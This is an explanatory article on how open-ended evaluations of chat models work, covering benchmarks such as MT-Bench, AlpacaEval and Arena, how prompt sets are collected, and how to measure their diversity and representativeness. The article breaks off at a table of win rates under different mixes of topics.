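# Evaluating chat models with open-ended, diverse prompts: how it is done and when the result can be trusted

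## What an open-ended evaluation measures

Open-ended evaluation measures how well a chat model handles requests that have many acceptable answers. A chat model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a large language model that its developers have trained further to respond to people's messages. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People ask chat models for drafts, advice, summaries and explanations, and most such requests are open-ended. Evaluators collect varied requests, have people or another model judge the answers, and turn the judgements into a score. Developers use the scores to choose between versions of a model, and buyers consult public rankings based on them.

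By contrast, most published tests of language models rely at least partly on exact matching, which compares the model's output with a stored correct answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks (standard tests, each with its own tasks and scoring rule) from leading conferences and found that 81.3% used exact matching, including 40.7% that used no other scoring method. Only 17.1% used a language model as judge, and 13.0% used human ratings. Exact matching is appealing because, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, two evaluators who accept the same stored answers will calculate the same accuracy from the same outputs.

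### Why an answer key does not work

Suppose a user tells a chat model that their manager took credit for their analysis, and asks for help with an email about it. A good answer might be a polite draft, a blunter one, advice to raise the matter in person instead, or a question about what the user hopes to achieve. An answer key could list several of these and still miss other good answers. An answer can also be good in one respect and bad in another. A draft might strike the right tone but get the facts of the complaint wrong, which a single right-or-wrong mark would not show.

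A looser method is to write one good reference answer and count how many words the model's answer shares with it. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, does this with runs of one to four words and penalizes answers that are too short. Counting shared words can favor a worse answer. If the reference email opens "I wanted to raise something about yesterday's meeting", a good first line such as "Could we find ten minutes to talk through how we present the project?" shares only the word "to" with it, while "I wanted to raise something about yesterday's meeting: you stole my work" matches all of it.

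Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) showed in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* that this problem occurs in practice. In one example, a person suggests going to see a film. The reference reply declines and a model's reply accepts, so the model's reasonable answer gets a BLEU score of 0. They then compared such scores with human ratings, using a correlation on which 1 means both rank the replies in the same order and 0 means no relation. The best BLEU variant reached 0.36 on Twitter conversations, and no variant got above 0.12 on technical support conversations. The ratings from two halves of the human panel correlated at about 0.95 on both.

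That largely settled the matter for years, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) dismissed overlap measures as ineffective for open-ended questions. More recently, *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) complicated this conclusion. It tested BLEU on about 900 pairs of answers that users had already voted on, with five reference answers written by strong language models for each prompt. The answer with the higher BLEU score was the users' choice 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for the longer answer. Two models trained specifically to predict human preferences did only two or three percentage points better than BLEU.

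Word overlap can therefore work, but its success seems to depend mostly on how good the references are. With a single reference from a weak model, agreement fell to 60.9%, below the rule of picking the longer answer. The method also did poorly on mathematics, probably because equivalent expressions can look quite different. An answer better than all five references would still lose marks if it were worded differently, so someone or something has to read the answer and decide whether it is good.

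Some open-ended requests have parts that a program can check. If the user asked for an email under 150 words, a program can count the words. Raschka recommends using such checks wherever they apply and judgement for the rest.

### From prompts to a claim

The evaluator starts with a prompt set, a collection of messages (prompts) for the model to answer. The evaluator sends each prompt to the model and records the answer and the settings that produced it, because chat models usually choose their words partly at random and may answer the same prompt differently the next time. A judge, either a person or an automated grader (a language model instructed to judge answers), then gives a verdict on each answer. The judge may mark the answer against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, or make a pairwise comparison by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. The evaluator averages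 the verdicts into a score. Someone then bases a claim on the score, such as that the model is the best choice for office writing.

The score is an average, and a short formula shows what it averages over:

S(m) = E[ g(x, y) ], with x drawn from p and y drawn from m(x)

Here m is the model, x is a prompt, and p is the distribution of prompts, meaning all the requests in question and how often each occurs. The answer y is "drawn from m(x)" because the model may answer the same prompt in different ways. The grader g takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, such as 1 for acceptable and 0 for unacceptable. E, for expectation, is the average over all prompts and answers, weighted by how often each occurs. Nobody can compute that average in full, so evaluators compute the mean over the prompts they have and hope that it is close to S(m).

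No term in the formula depends on the model alone, and p, the mix of prompts, affects the score more than people tend to notice. Changing it can reverse a ranking even when the models stay the same. Suppose two invented models, Ada and Bix, handle writing and coding requests. Ada succeeds on 80% of writing requests and 40% of coding requests, and Bix on 60% and 70%. If three quarters of the prompts concern writing and the rest concern coding, Ada scores 70% and Bix 62.5%. If three quarters concern coding instead, Ada scores 50% and Bix 67.5%.

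In pairwise comparisons, g also depends on a second model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) defines the win rate of a model m over a baseline b, a fixed model used as the common opponent, as 100 · E[ f(z_m, z_b, x) ]. Here z_m and z_b are the two models' answers to prompt x, and f is the grader's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the first answer. A model compared with itself gets exactly 50%. A win rate of 60% means little unless the reader knows which model was the baseline.

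### Three designs

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a set of 80 fixed questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, roleplay and coding. Each question has a follow-up. For example, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii and then has to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. OpenAI's GPT-4 grades the answers, and Zheng and colleagues tested its grading against human votes.

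AlpacaEval uses 805 fixed instructions, which its makers chose to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chat model. The evaluated model and a baseline both answer each instruction, and an automated grader compares the two answers. In the version Dubois and colleagues describe, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the grader, and the result is a win rate.

Chatbot Arena takes its prompts from visitors to its website instead of using a fixed set. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, was later called LMArena, and was renamed Arena in January 2026.

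*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluations by whether their questions are fixed or live and whether they score responses against known correct answers or by preferences.

| | Known correct answers | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions | MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test | MT-Bench, AlpacaEval |
| Live questions | New problems from programming contests | Arena |

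Open-ended evaluation falls in the right-hand column. Fixed questions are easy to rerun and give every model the same task, but they can leak into training data. Live questions stay fresh, but no two models get exactly the same ones.

A visitor to Arena writes a prompt, and the platform chooses two models and shows their answers side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation with both before voting. The version of the site studied in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) had four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast once the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, and the platform draws new models after every vote. A statistical formula converts the votes into one strength score per model.

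Chiang and colleagues asked visitors to compare answers rather than grade them because it is hard to get a large crowd of strangers to apply one grading standard, whereas anyone can say which of two emails they would rather send. They left the prompt box empty to encourage variety. In the formula, p is whatever visitors type and g is whatever they like, and the same person supplies both.

### Four ways the score can mislead

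An evaluator can carry out every step correctly and still get a number that points the wrong way.

The prompts in an evaluation may not represent the uses that matter. Tatsu Lab's *alpaca eval* documentation cautions that AlpacaEval's instructions might not represent advanced uses of language models. Arena's prompts come from real users, but from a particular set of them. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the data reflect people's decisions to use the site and then to vote. The decision to vote could matter a good deal. By mid-2026 the platform had hosted more than 700 million conversations and collected about 82 million votes, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, although some of those took place in modes that have no voting.

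The grader may reward the wrong thing. Tatsu Lab lists a preference for style over factual accuracy among the possible biases of automated graders, and AlpacaEval's grader favoured longer answers. Human judges may have similar biases. Dubois and colleagues treat Arena's votes as the best large-scale evidence available, but they suspect that internet users attend more to surface features than to accuracy. The person with the difficult email can tell whether a draft sounds right, but may not be able to tell whether its remark about employment law is correct.

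The sample of prompts may be too small. Suppose two models are equally good and a judge picks a winner on each of 80 prompts. About three times in ten, one model will win 45 or more by luck, which can look like a real difference in quality. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmarks in their review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

Finally, developers may have tuned the model to the test. A model trained on the prompts, or to suit the grader's tastes, can score higher without getting better at other requests. Choosing among variants can also raise a score. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* policy allows a developer to test several unreleased variants of a model on the site before making any of them public. Each variant's score is partly luck, and the highest-scoring variant has probably had better luck than the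 others. Arena marks such a score as preliminary until enough new votes have come in after the release. Those votes should correct for the luck, but not for how closely the model fits the tastes of Arena's voters.

### Reliability, validity and the claim

Collecting more verdicts solves only the problem of a small sample. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Xiao, Zhang et al., 2023) uses a distinction from educational testing that explains why. An observed score differs from the true score because of random error, which averages out over repeated measurements, and systematic error, which recurs in every measurement. Random error reduces reliability, or how consistent results are when a measurement is repeated, while systematic error reduces validity, or how well a test measures what it claims to measure.

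A measure can easily be reliable without being valid. The rule "always pick the longer answer" is perfectly reliable because it returns the same verdict on the same pair every time, and it matched users' votes in about two-thirds of cases in Chang and colleagues' data. But it is not a valid measure of whether an email is any good. Reliability still matters because random error limits how closely two measures can agree. Xiao and colleagues give that limit as the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities, where 1 means no random error. If a grader's reliability is 0.81 and the human panel's is 0.64, the correlation between them cannot be expected to exceed 0.72, however valid the grader is.

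The study by Chen and colleagues shows how much reliability can depend on what the judge is asked. It analyzed 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The rise remained after controlling for the kind of prompt, and it appeared within the same voters over time, so the most likely explanation is that people had come to expect more. Yet among the votes that named a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. Anyone who tracked quality by "both are bad" votes would have concluded that unchanged models were getting worse, an error that tracking wins would have avoided. This is a good argument for pairwise comparison, but as Raschka points out, a win does not show that the winner is good enough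 to use.

Validity is harder to establish because it depends on what someone wants to conclude from the test. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) calls for more evidence the further a conclusion goes beyond what the test measured. In the paper's example, a system solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This result is decent evidence that the system can also answer textbook questions in linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert.

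Open-ended scores get stretched in the same way. Suppose a model wins 60% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. Saying that the automated grader preferred its answers to the baseline's on those 805 instructions does little more than report the measurement. Concluding that people would prefer them too requires evidence that the grader agrees with people. Concluding that the model will help employees handle difficult emails better requires evidence about the emails they actually need to write, and ideally about what happened after they sent them.

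An evaluation is trustworthy only in relation to a stated claim. For example, Tatsu Lab recommends AlpacaEval for quick, repeated checks during model development, but advises against using it to replace human evaluation in major decisions such as whether to release a model.

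## Collecting the prompts

Evaluators usually set the mix of requests (the p in the score's formula) indirectly, by choosing where to get their prompts. An evaluator who writes the questions ends up with a different mix from one who collects them from the public through a website.

### Writing the questions by hand

Zheng and colleagues wrote MT-Bench's questions themselves. The questions fall into eight categories: writing, roleplay, coding, extraction, reasoning, math, knowledge of the sciences, and knowledge of the humanities and social sciences. Evaluators who write their own questions know why each one is there, and they can include kinds of requests that real users rarely make.

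The drawback is that the designers invent the mix of prompts. Coding and math each make up 12.5% of MT-Bench because it has eight equal categories. Zheng and colleagues also wanted the questions both to cover common uses and to be hard enough to tell models apart, and these aims conflict. One math question asks for f(2), where f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, and the follow-up asks for an x at which f(x) is zero. Since f(2) is zero, a model that answered the first part correctly already has the answer to the second. This is a good test of whether a model can use its own earlier answer, but it isn't open-ended, and few people ask a chatbot such questions.

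AlpacaEval's instructions are closer to real use because they are modelled on requests to the Alpaca demo. There are 805 of them, so one odd question counts for about 0.12% of the score, compared with 1.25% in MT-Bench. But a demo mostly attracts people who want to see what a model can do, and they probably type different things from people with work to finish. The set is also fixed, so it doesn't reflect any changes in how people have used chatbots since the demo.

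### Live visitors

Arena's visitors write their own prompts. By January 2024, Chiang and colleagues had collected about 243,000 conversations from 90,000 people, or fewer than three per person on average. About 77% of the conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. The average conversation lasted 1.3 turns, where a turn is one message from the user and the model's reply. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. They also warned that prompts from a chat website might not reflect specialized fields or the way businesses build models into their products.

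The platform's rules also shape the set of prompts. To keep the models anonymous, Chiang and colleagues used keywords to remove conversations that mentioned a model or its maker. The filter makes sense for voting, but it probably also removed innocent requests, such as one to summarize a news story about OpenAI.

The best data on ordinary use comes from the companies that run the chatbots. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people who write mainly in a language other than English made up more than half of ChatGPT's active users by June 2026. This figure isn't directly comparable with Arena's, which counts conversations rather than users and is more than two years older. Even so, an evaluator who relied on Arena's early prompts would have learned little about how models handle Portuguese or Arabic, two of ChatGPT's three leading languages after English.

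The topics differ too. In OpenAI's October 2026 data, practical advice had become the largest category of ChatGPT requests at 28.1%, while coding help had fallen to 4.6% (Rijo, 2026, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*). About one message in five sought information (Southern, 2026, *ChatGPT Data*). Work-related requests fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of the total (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*). Measured against the 4.6% figure, MT-Bench overrepresents coding nearly threefold.

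That conclusion holds only for the people in the data. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers accounts that individuals manage and leaves out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI cautions that the data probably underrepresents business and technical use. A 4.6% weight for coding would be too low for a company choosing a model for its programmers.

Outside researchers can check such figures by asking users for their histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their complete ChatGPT records, a total of 202,590 conversations. Personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each country, and coursework was about as common as work. The mix of topics was close to OpenAI's global figures when the researchers applied OpenAI's own 24 categories. But when they had a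 program group each country's conversations by content, they found uses that the standard categories had hidden. Health was the largest group in India and Brazil, translation between Urdu and English was the largest in Pakistan, and current affairs was the second largest in Nigeria.

These participants aren't typical either. They do paid piecework online, two thirds of them are men, and many are students. But the study shows that a list of categories can look complete and still miss what a whole country uses a chatbot for. An evaluator who starts from MT-Bench's eight categories has no obvious reason to write a translation prompt, let alone a religious question.

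People's requests also change as they get used to a chatbot. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants started with a narrow set of uses and gradually raised a wider range of topics, including more sensitive ones such as mental health. In OpenAI's June data, users had tried twice as many distinct tasks six months after signing up as at the start. A site where the average visitor contributes fewer than three conversations may therefore collect mostly the requests people make when trying out a chatbot.

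### Joining a conversation already under way

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025) describes a public ranking designed to avoid this problem. Registered users chat with whichever model they like in Scale's app. The app sometimes offers a comparison, which the user can decline before seeing any answers. If the user accepts, the current model and a challenger answer the latest message with their names hidden. The user picks the left answer, the right answer, "both good" or "both bad". The conversation then continues from the winning answer, or from the current model's answer after a tie, and the app suggests switching to the winner.

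On Showdown, the request comes out of something the user was already doing, and both models receive the whole preceding conversation. On Arena, a visitor who wants to compare two models has to think of something to ask them. Showdown's prompts look more like everyday use than Arena's. Coding accounts for 12.4% of them and reasoning for 4.0%, and Scale's classifier rated most of them three or below out of five for difficulty.

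This design introduces a bias because the current model wrote the earlier replies and the user chose to talk to it. Scale AI adds a term to its ranking formula for which of the two models was the current one. The term corrects for a constant advantage, but not for one that grows with conversation length or differs between models.

The users are also unusual. English makes up 64.8% of prompts, which is closer to ChatGPT's mix than Arena's 77% was, but 88.6% of users have been to college and more than half fall into Scale's graduate or professional groups. Scale got the education figures from users' résumés, which people don't normally submit to use a chatbot. About 60% of participants took part in three comparisons or fewer, which Scale takes as a sign that its users are casual rather than enthusiasts. This suggests that a few heavy voters aren't deciding the ranking, but it doesn't show that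 the voters are typical of chatbot users.

Scale also sells evaluation services, which the ranking advertises as well as informing the public, so its rules on data are worth checking. Scale promises not to give outsiders the votes behind the ranking, or any similar data gathered in the previous 60 days. After 60 days it may supply the similar data, so developers could train on prompts much like the ones used to rank their models.

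### Logs of real conversations

An evaluator can also collect conversations that people started for reasons other than comparing models. Two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which comes from the researchers behind Arena, contain roughly a million conversations each. Such logs include requests that evaluators would not think of, along with spelling mistakes and half-explained problems.

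These collections still depend on who contributed to them. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella point out that the users in both collections chose to chat through an unusual interface, which tilts the data towards technical people. A newer collection, *ShareChat* (2025), covers five chatbots, but unevenly. One of its analyses used 101,989 conversations from ChatGPT and only 946 from Claude, so it mainly describes ChatGPT users.

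A provider's own traffic is its best source of prompts for testing whether a new version will serve its customers better, because it most closely matches what they want. Outsiders usually see only summary statistics, which they can't turn into prompts. Traffic also depends on what the product can do. After OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, requests involving images and other media rose to 7.8% of messages, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). A text-only prompt set misses all of these requests. People probably also stop asking for things a chatbot does badly, so its logs would contain too few of the requests that expose its weaknesses.

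Raw logs need sorting before they can serve as an open-ended prompt set. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, built one called Infinity-Chat from WildChat. They started with 37,426 GPT-4 conversations, each consisting of a single non-toxic English query of 15 to 200 characters. GPT-4o then labelled each query by whether the user wanted meaningful information or was merely greeting the model or asking about it, and by whether the query allowed one valid answer or many. The pipeline also reworded ambiguous queries. This left 26,070 open-ended queries and 8,817 closed ones, so most short requests are open-ended according to GPT-4o's labels.

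To describe the open-ended queries, Jiang and colleagues read about 100 of them, gave them tentative labels, and grouped and refined the labels into six top-level categories with 17 subcategories. The top-level categories include creative content generation, brainstorming, hypothetical scenarios and skill development. GPT-4o then applied the scheme to the whole set. It could give a query several labels and propose new ones, and its proposals added 314 types.

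Creative content generation applied to 58.0% of queries, explanations of concepts to 23.6%, skill development to 23.5% and brainstorming to 15.2%. The shares add up to more than 100% because a query can belong to several categories. The scheme helps identify what a prompt set lacks, but the shares cover only the queries that remained after filtering. The limit of 200 characters, about 35 words, removes almost every request that includes a pasted document, such as an email the user wants help answering.

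### Choosing hard prompts: BenchBuilder and Arena-Hard

Many real prompts are too easy to reveal which of two models is stronger. Chiang and colleagues sampled 30 Arena prompts from each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo compare GPT-4's answers with those of Llama-2-70b-chat, a weaker model. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming but only 53.3% on film recommendations, where both models did well enough. An evaluator limited to 500 verdicts therefore learns more about which model is stronger by using programming prompts.

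*From Crowdsourced Data to High-quality Benchmarks* turns this into an automatic procedure called BenchBuilder. Its best-known product is Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of 500 prompts taken from Arena. The steps are as follows:

1. A program converts each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar content lie close together, and groups neighbouring prompts into topics.
2. A language model checks each prompt for seven signs of a good test question, such as whether it takes specialist knowledge to answer. A prompt gets one point for each sign, up to seven.
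3. The program averages the points within each topic and discards the topics with low averages. For the first version, Arena kept 250 topics that averaged at least six points. Topics such as "Design Styles and Influences", full of trivial or ambiguous questions, scored lower.
4. The program draws two prompts at random from each remaining topic, which makes 500.

To test whether the points were meaningful, the makers sampled 50 prompts at each score and again compared GPT-4 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. GPT-4 won more often on prompts with more points, and the trend was similar for other pairs of a stronger and a weaker model. Since no person has to read the prompts, an evaluator can rerun the procedure whenever new ones arrive.

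As a result, Arena-Hard no longer represents what people ask on Arena, let alone elsewhere. Its makers describe it as consisting mostly of well-defined technical problems. The last step, drawing two prompts per topic, adds a less obvious distortion by giving a topic that thousands of people raised the same weight as one that a few dozen raised.

Figures from Chiang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much this can matter. GPT-4's win rate averages 80% across the four coding topics they tested and 59% across the other four, which were poetry, wordplay, travel and films. If those eight topics stood for all requests, GPT-4 would win 80% of the time on a prompt set made up entirely of coding, and about 60% on a set with ChatGPT's 4.6% share of coding. GPT-4 comes out ahead either way, so hard prompts are a sensible choice for finding out which of two models is stronger, but a poor one for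 estimating how much difference the better model will make to a customer. If the models have opposite strengths, like Ada and Bix, hard prompts could even put the wrong one ahead.

The makers seem to have recognized the gap. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*, a summary of the project's code repository, lists 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative writing prompts in version 2.0.

### Experts, machines and a mixed design

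Some important requests rarely appear in prompts collected from a crowd. A hospital may care most about how a model responds when a patient mentions a dangerous symptom in passing, and a thousand ordinary health questions might not include such a message. An expert can write that prompt on purpose, and knows which wrong answers would sound convincing. But expert prompts are often too polished, because specialists tend to include only the relevant details. A patient might write three rambling lines and mention the symptom last.

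A language model can write thousands of prompts cheaply. It is good at controlled variations, such as the same question with the opposite political slant, that would take a person a long time to write in quantity. However, its output tends to lack variety. Jiang and colleagues took 100 open-ended queries and had each model answer each one 50 times, with settings meant to encourage variety. They measured how similar the answers were on a scale where answers to unrelated queries score between 0.1 and 0.2. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same query averaged above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, and rewording a query still produced some identical phrases.

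Jiang and colleagues studied answers rather than test questions, but "write a question that a worried tenant might ask" is also an open-ended request. A model given that request 50 times will probably write similar questions, so the evaluator has to supply the variety, for example by specifying a different situation each time.

Each source has different weaknesses, so evaluators can combine them. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) use this design in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* to evaluate how models handle news and politics. They take real questions from forums and social media with minimal editing. Experts add prompts for cases that rarely come up there, such as hostile or loaded wording. Synthetic prompts fill the remaining gaps and supply matched pairs with opposite political leanings.

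To find the gaps, Goldfarb and colleagues place every prompt on a grid with three dimensions:

| Dimension | Categories |
|---|---|
| Subject | Government and politics; economic policy; social policy; environment and energy; technology and society; foreign policy and security; transnational issues; conflict and war; global economy |
| Task | Asking for information; playing a role or perspective; producing a policy document; responding to a charged question |
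| Complexity | Factual; interpretive; analytical; normative; strategic |

Nine subjects, four tasks and five levels of complexity make a grid of 180 cells, not counting any that the evaluators add for a particular customer. Empty cells show the evaluators which prompts to write next. Filling the grid with even ten prompts per cell, MT-Bench's number per category, would take 1,800 prompts. A full grid also doesn't reflect how often people make each kind of request. They may ask a hundred factual questions about an election for every request for a strategic analysis of energy policy, but a plain average over the cells would count the two kinds equally.

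Goldfarb and colleagues aim to keep about 65% of the prompts the same from one round to the next and refresh the rest as events move on, since a fixed set would soon be out of date. If a model's overall score rises by five points and its score on the unchanged prompts also rises, the model has probably improved. If its score on the unchanged prompts is flat, the new prompts may just be easier.

Goldfarb and colleagues lock the core set of prompts before each run so that nobody can adjust it after seeing how a model did. They also keep the prompts unpublished, because developers could otherwise tune their models to them. This is a reasonable trade-off, but it means that a reader who suspects the prompts favour one model can't check them. They do publish their grading standards and how they validated them.

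### One prompt or a whole conversation

Most of these sets judge the answer to each prompt on its own. This takes little work, but it leaves out anything that appears only later in a conversation. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, two models answered a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds. Both answered that the money supply increases, so they looked equally good on that question. The user then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, repeated that the money supply increases. Vicuna-13B, a chat model built from it, discussed borrowing costs, prices and jobs, although it got the direction of interest rates wrong.

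Live voting doesn't automatically solve this. Arena's early conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so at least about seven in ten must have ended after the first answer.

Earlier messages can also change what a later one means. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, one author read 400 conversations in which users shared feelings or personal circumstances, a type that had grown to about a fifth of the total. Nearly all also contained a request that depended on what the user had disclosed. One person described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap would be acceptable in India. Another pasted a verse of scripture and asked for an explanation, then described a religious role that poor health was making hard to fulfil. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella observe that by then the question was no longer about the verse. An evaluator who extracted only the request for an explanation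 would test a request the user had moved past.

Real conversations are hard to replay with a new model because a user's second message responds to the first answer. If someone wrote "make the second option shorter" and the new model offered only one option, the message makes no sense. MT-Bench avoids this with follow-ups that work after almost any answer, such as an instruction to rewrite the previous response. Another solution is to give every model the same conversation up to some point and judge only the next reply, much as Showdown does. This tests whether a model can use the context, but not whether it would have saved the user effort by asking a good question three messages earlier.

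The evaluator can also simulate the user by giving a language model a role, a goal and some background, and having it talk to the model under evaluation. In the case of the stolen analysis, the simulated employee might know that the manager has done this before but mention it only if asked. A chat model that asks a sensible question first can then write a better email than one that drafts immediately. The simulated employee can respond to whatever each model writes, and the evaluator can repeat the conversation hundreds of times.

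A simulated user may be unrealistically cooperative, explaining its problem clearly, answering every question and staying patient to the end. The evaluation would then overrate a model that asks six questions before doing anything, when a real employee might close the window after the second. Simulated users are also likely to resemble one another, for the same reason that machine-written prompts do, and they may use tidy English where real people don't. In the Indian conversations that Roy Chowdhury and Garimella collected, 88.6% of those that asked ChatGPT to carry out a task were in English, but only 68.7% of the expressive ones were. An evaluator with even a small sample of real conversations can check for these faults by comparing how soon real and simulated users give up, how much they reveal before asking, and which language they use.

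## Checking whether the prompts are diverse and representative

A prompt set is diverse if it covers many different kinds of request. It is representative if each kind makes up the same share of the set as of the use that the score is meant to describe. A set can have one property without the other. If nearly everyone who writes to a tenants' advice service asks about deposits, a representative set for that service will be nearly all deposit questions, so it won't be diverse. An evaluator can check diversity from the prompts alone, but checking representativeness also requires information about the intended use.

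### Counting topics

The usual way to measure diversity is to group the prompts by topic and count the groups. Chiang and colleagues did this for Arena's prompts in four steps:

1. An embedding model, the kind of program that BenchBuilder uses to place similar prompts close together, turned each prompt into a vector (a list) of 1,536 numbers.
2. An algorithm called UMAP reduced each vector to five numbers while trying to keep similar prompts close together. Groups are hard to find in 1,536 dimensions because most points there are about equally far apart.
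3. A second algorithm, HDBSCAN, searched for dense clusters of at least 32 prompts. It works out the number of clusters itself and leaves out prompts that don't fit into any of them.
4. GPT-4 Turbo read ten prompts from each cluster and wrote a label for the topic.

The procedure found 600 clusters, including poetry, coding, mathematics and medical questions. The largest held about 1% of the prompts, and most held less than 0.5%. The clusters also lay fairly far apart, so they covered many different subjects. This is good evidence that no single topic dominated Arena.

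The number 600, though, means little outside this procedure. With a minimum cluster size of 32, a set of 500 prompts can't have more than 15 clusters, however varied it is. HDBSCAN also leaves out isolated prompts, so the most unusual requests may not count. To compare two sets fairly, an evaluator should pool them, cluster the pool once, and see how each set's prompts are spread across the clusters.

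A plain count also treats a topic with one prompt like a topic with a thousand. The effective number of topics corrects for this. If pᵢ is the share of prompts in topic i, then

effective number = exp(H), where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

H is the entropy, which measures how evenly the prompts are spread across topics. Ten equally common topics give an effective number of 10. If one topic holds 91% of the prompts and nine others hold 1% each, the effective number is about 1.65, which describes the set better than "ten topics" does.

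The same formula puts rough limits on Arena. If its 600 clusters covered all the prompts, the effective number would be at least 90, because the largest share is 1.1%, and at most 600. MT-Bench, with its eight equal categories, scores 8 by its own labels. Arena-Hard's first version took two prompts from each of 250 topics, so it scores 250, the maximum for that many topics, yet it consists mostly of well-defined technical problems. The formula counts Python and C++ as two topics, just as it does Python and poetry, so an evaluator should also check how similar the topics are.

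### What a topic count misses

Topic labels are a poor guide to difficulty. Two of Arena's clusters were "Python Coding Basics" and "Python Game Programming Challenge". In a small comparison by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70b-chat 65.0% of the time on the first and 96.7% on the second. A coarser clustering could have merged the two and hidden the difference.

Some embedding models place a question in Hindi close to its English translation, so an all-English set can look as diverse as a multilingual one. Others place the two far apart, so the same question counts as a new topic in each language. Counting languages separately is safer.

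A user's intent may not appear in the prompt's wording. A law student and a tenant about to sign a lease might paste the same clause and ask what it means, but the tenant also needs to know whether to sign. An embedding of the prompt can't distinguish these two needs. It also misses anything the user said earlier in the conversation unless the evaluator includes those messages.

One solution is to give every prompt several labels. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2026) does this with BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 test questions from 54 benchmarks in ten languages. A language model labels each question by subject, required skill and whether it concerns a particular culture. By these labels, 65.1% of the English questions fall outside the subjects their benchmark is advertised as covering. One general question-answering test, for instance, included questions about Indian currency. The labelling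 model matched the reference answer for the subject 87.1% of the time, so some labels are wrong, but far too few to explain the mismatch. A test's name therefore doesn't reliably indicate what the test contains.

Even a correct list of topics doesn't show how many different abilities a test measures. Sha and Zhao (2026) estimated this number in *BenchScope* from models' results rather than the wording of the questions. They made a table with a row for each question and a column for each model, entering 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. They then subtracted each row's average from its entries to remove differences in question difficulty. A standard technique splits the remaining differences between models into independent patterns. If λᵢ is the share of the variation that pattern i accounts for, the effective dimensionality is 1/Σλᵢ². This measure is similar to the effective number of topics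 but gives large shares more influence. For example, one share of 91% and nine shares of 1% each give 1.2 instead of 1.65.

MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, covers 14 subjects. When Sha and Zhao compared models by their scores in each subject, the effective dimensionality (roughly, the number of independent patterns in the results) was only 1.1, because models that did well in one subject nearly always did well in the rest. BigCodeBench covers only practical coding, but its effective dimensionality was 29. That figure is an upper bound, and only about eight of the patterns stood out from chance. Still, the effective dimensionality was about 18 for 100 BigCodeBench tasks that all used one software library and about 19 for 100 tasks spread over seven libraries. Varying the reasoning that a task demands seems to matter more than varying its subject.

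Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, reached a similar conclusion with a different method. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, they found no sign that questions with similar wording produced similar patterns of success and failure across models. But ANLI also includes people's explanations of why a model got a question wrong, and questions with similar explanations did produce similar results. For example, some people wrote that the model couldn't do arithmetic. Two questions about unrelated subjects can therefore test the same weakness.

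Nearly all of this evidence comes from tests with answer keys or automatic pass-or-fail checks. It also depends on which models the researchers included. When Sha and Zhao cut the number of models from 153 to 10, BigCodeBench's figure fell from 29 to 7. They caution that two abilities may be distinct even if current models happen to be good or bad at both. An evaluator shouldn't drop economics from a prompt set just because today's models do equally well at economics and biology, since the next model may not.

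### Why diversity isn't enough

Two of the Arena topics, film recommendations (where GPT-4 won 53.3% of the time) and Python game programming (96.7%), show how sets can be equally diverse and give very different scores. Suppose an evaluator mixes the two topics in different proportions:

| Film recommendations | Python games | Effective number of topics | GPT-4's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 1.65 | 62% |
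| 50% | 50% | 2.00 | 75% |
| 20% | 80% | 1.65 | 88% |

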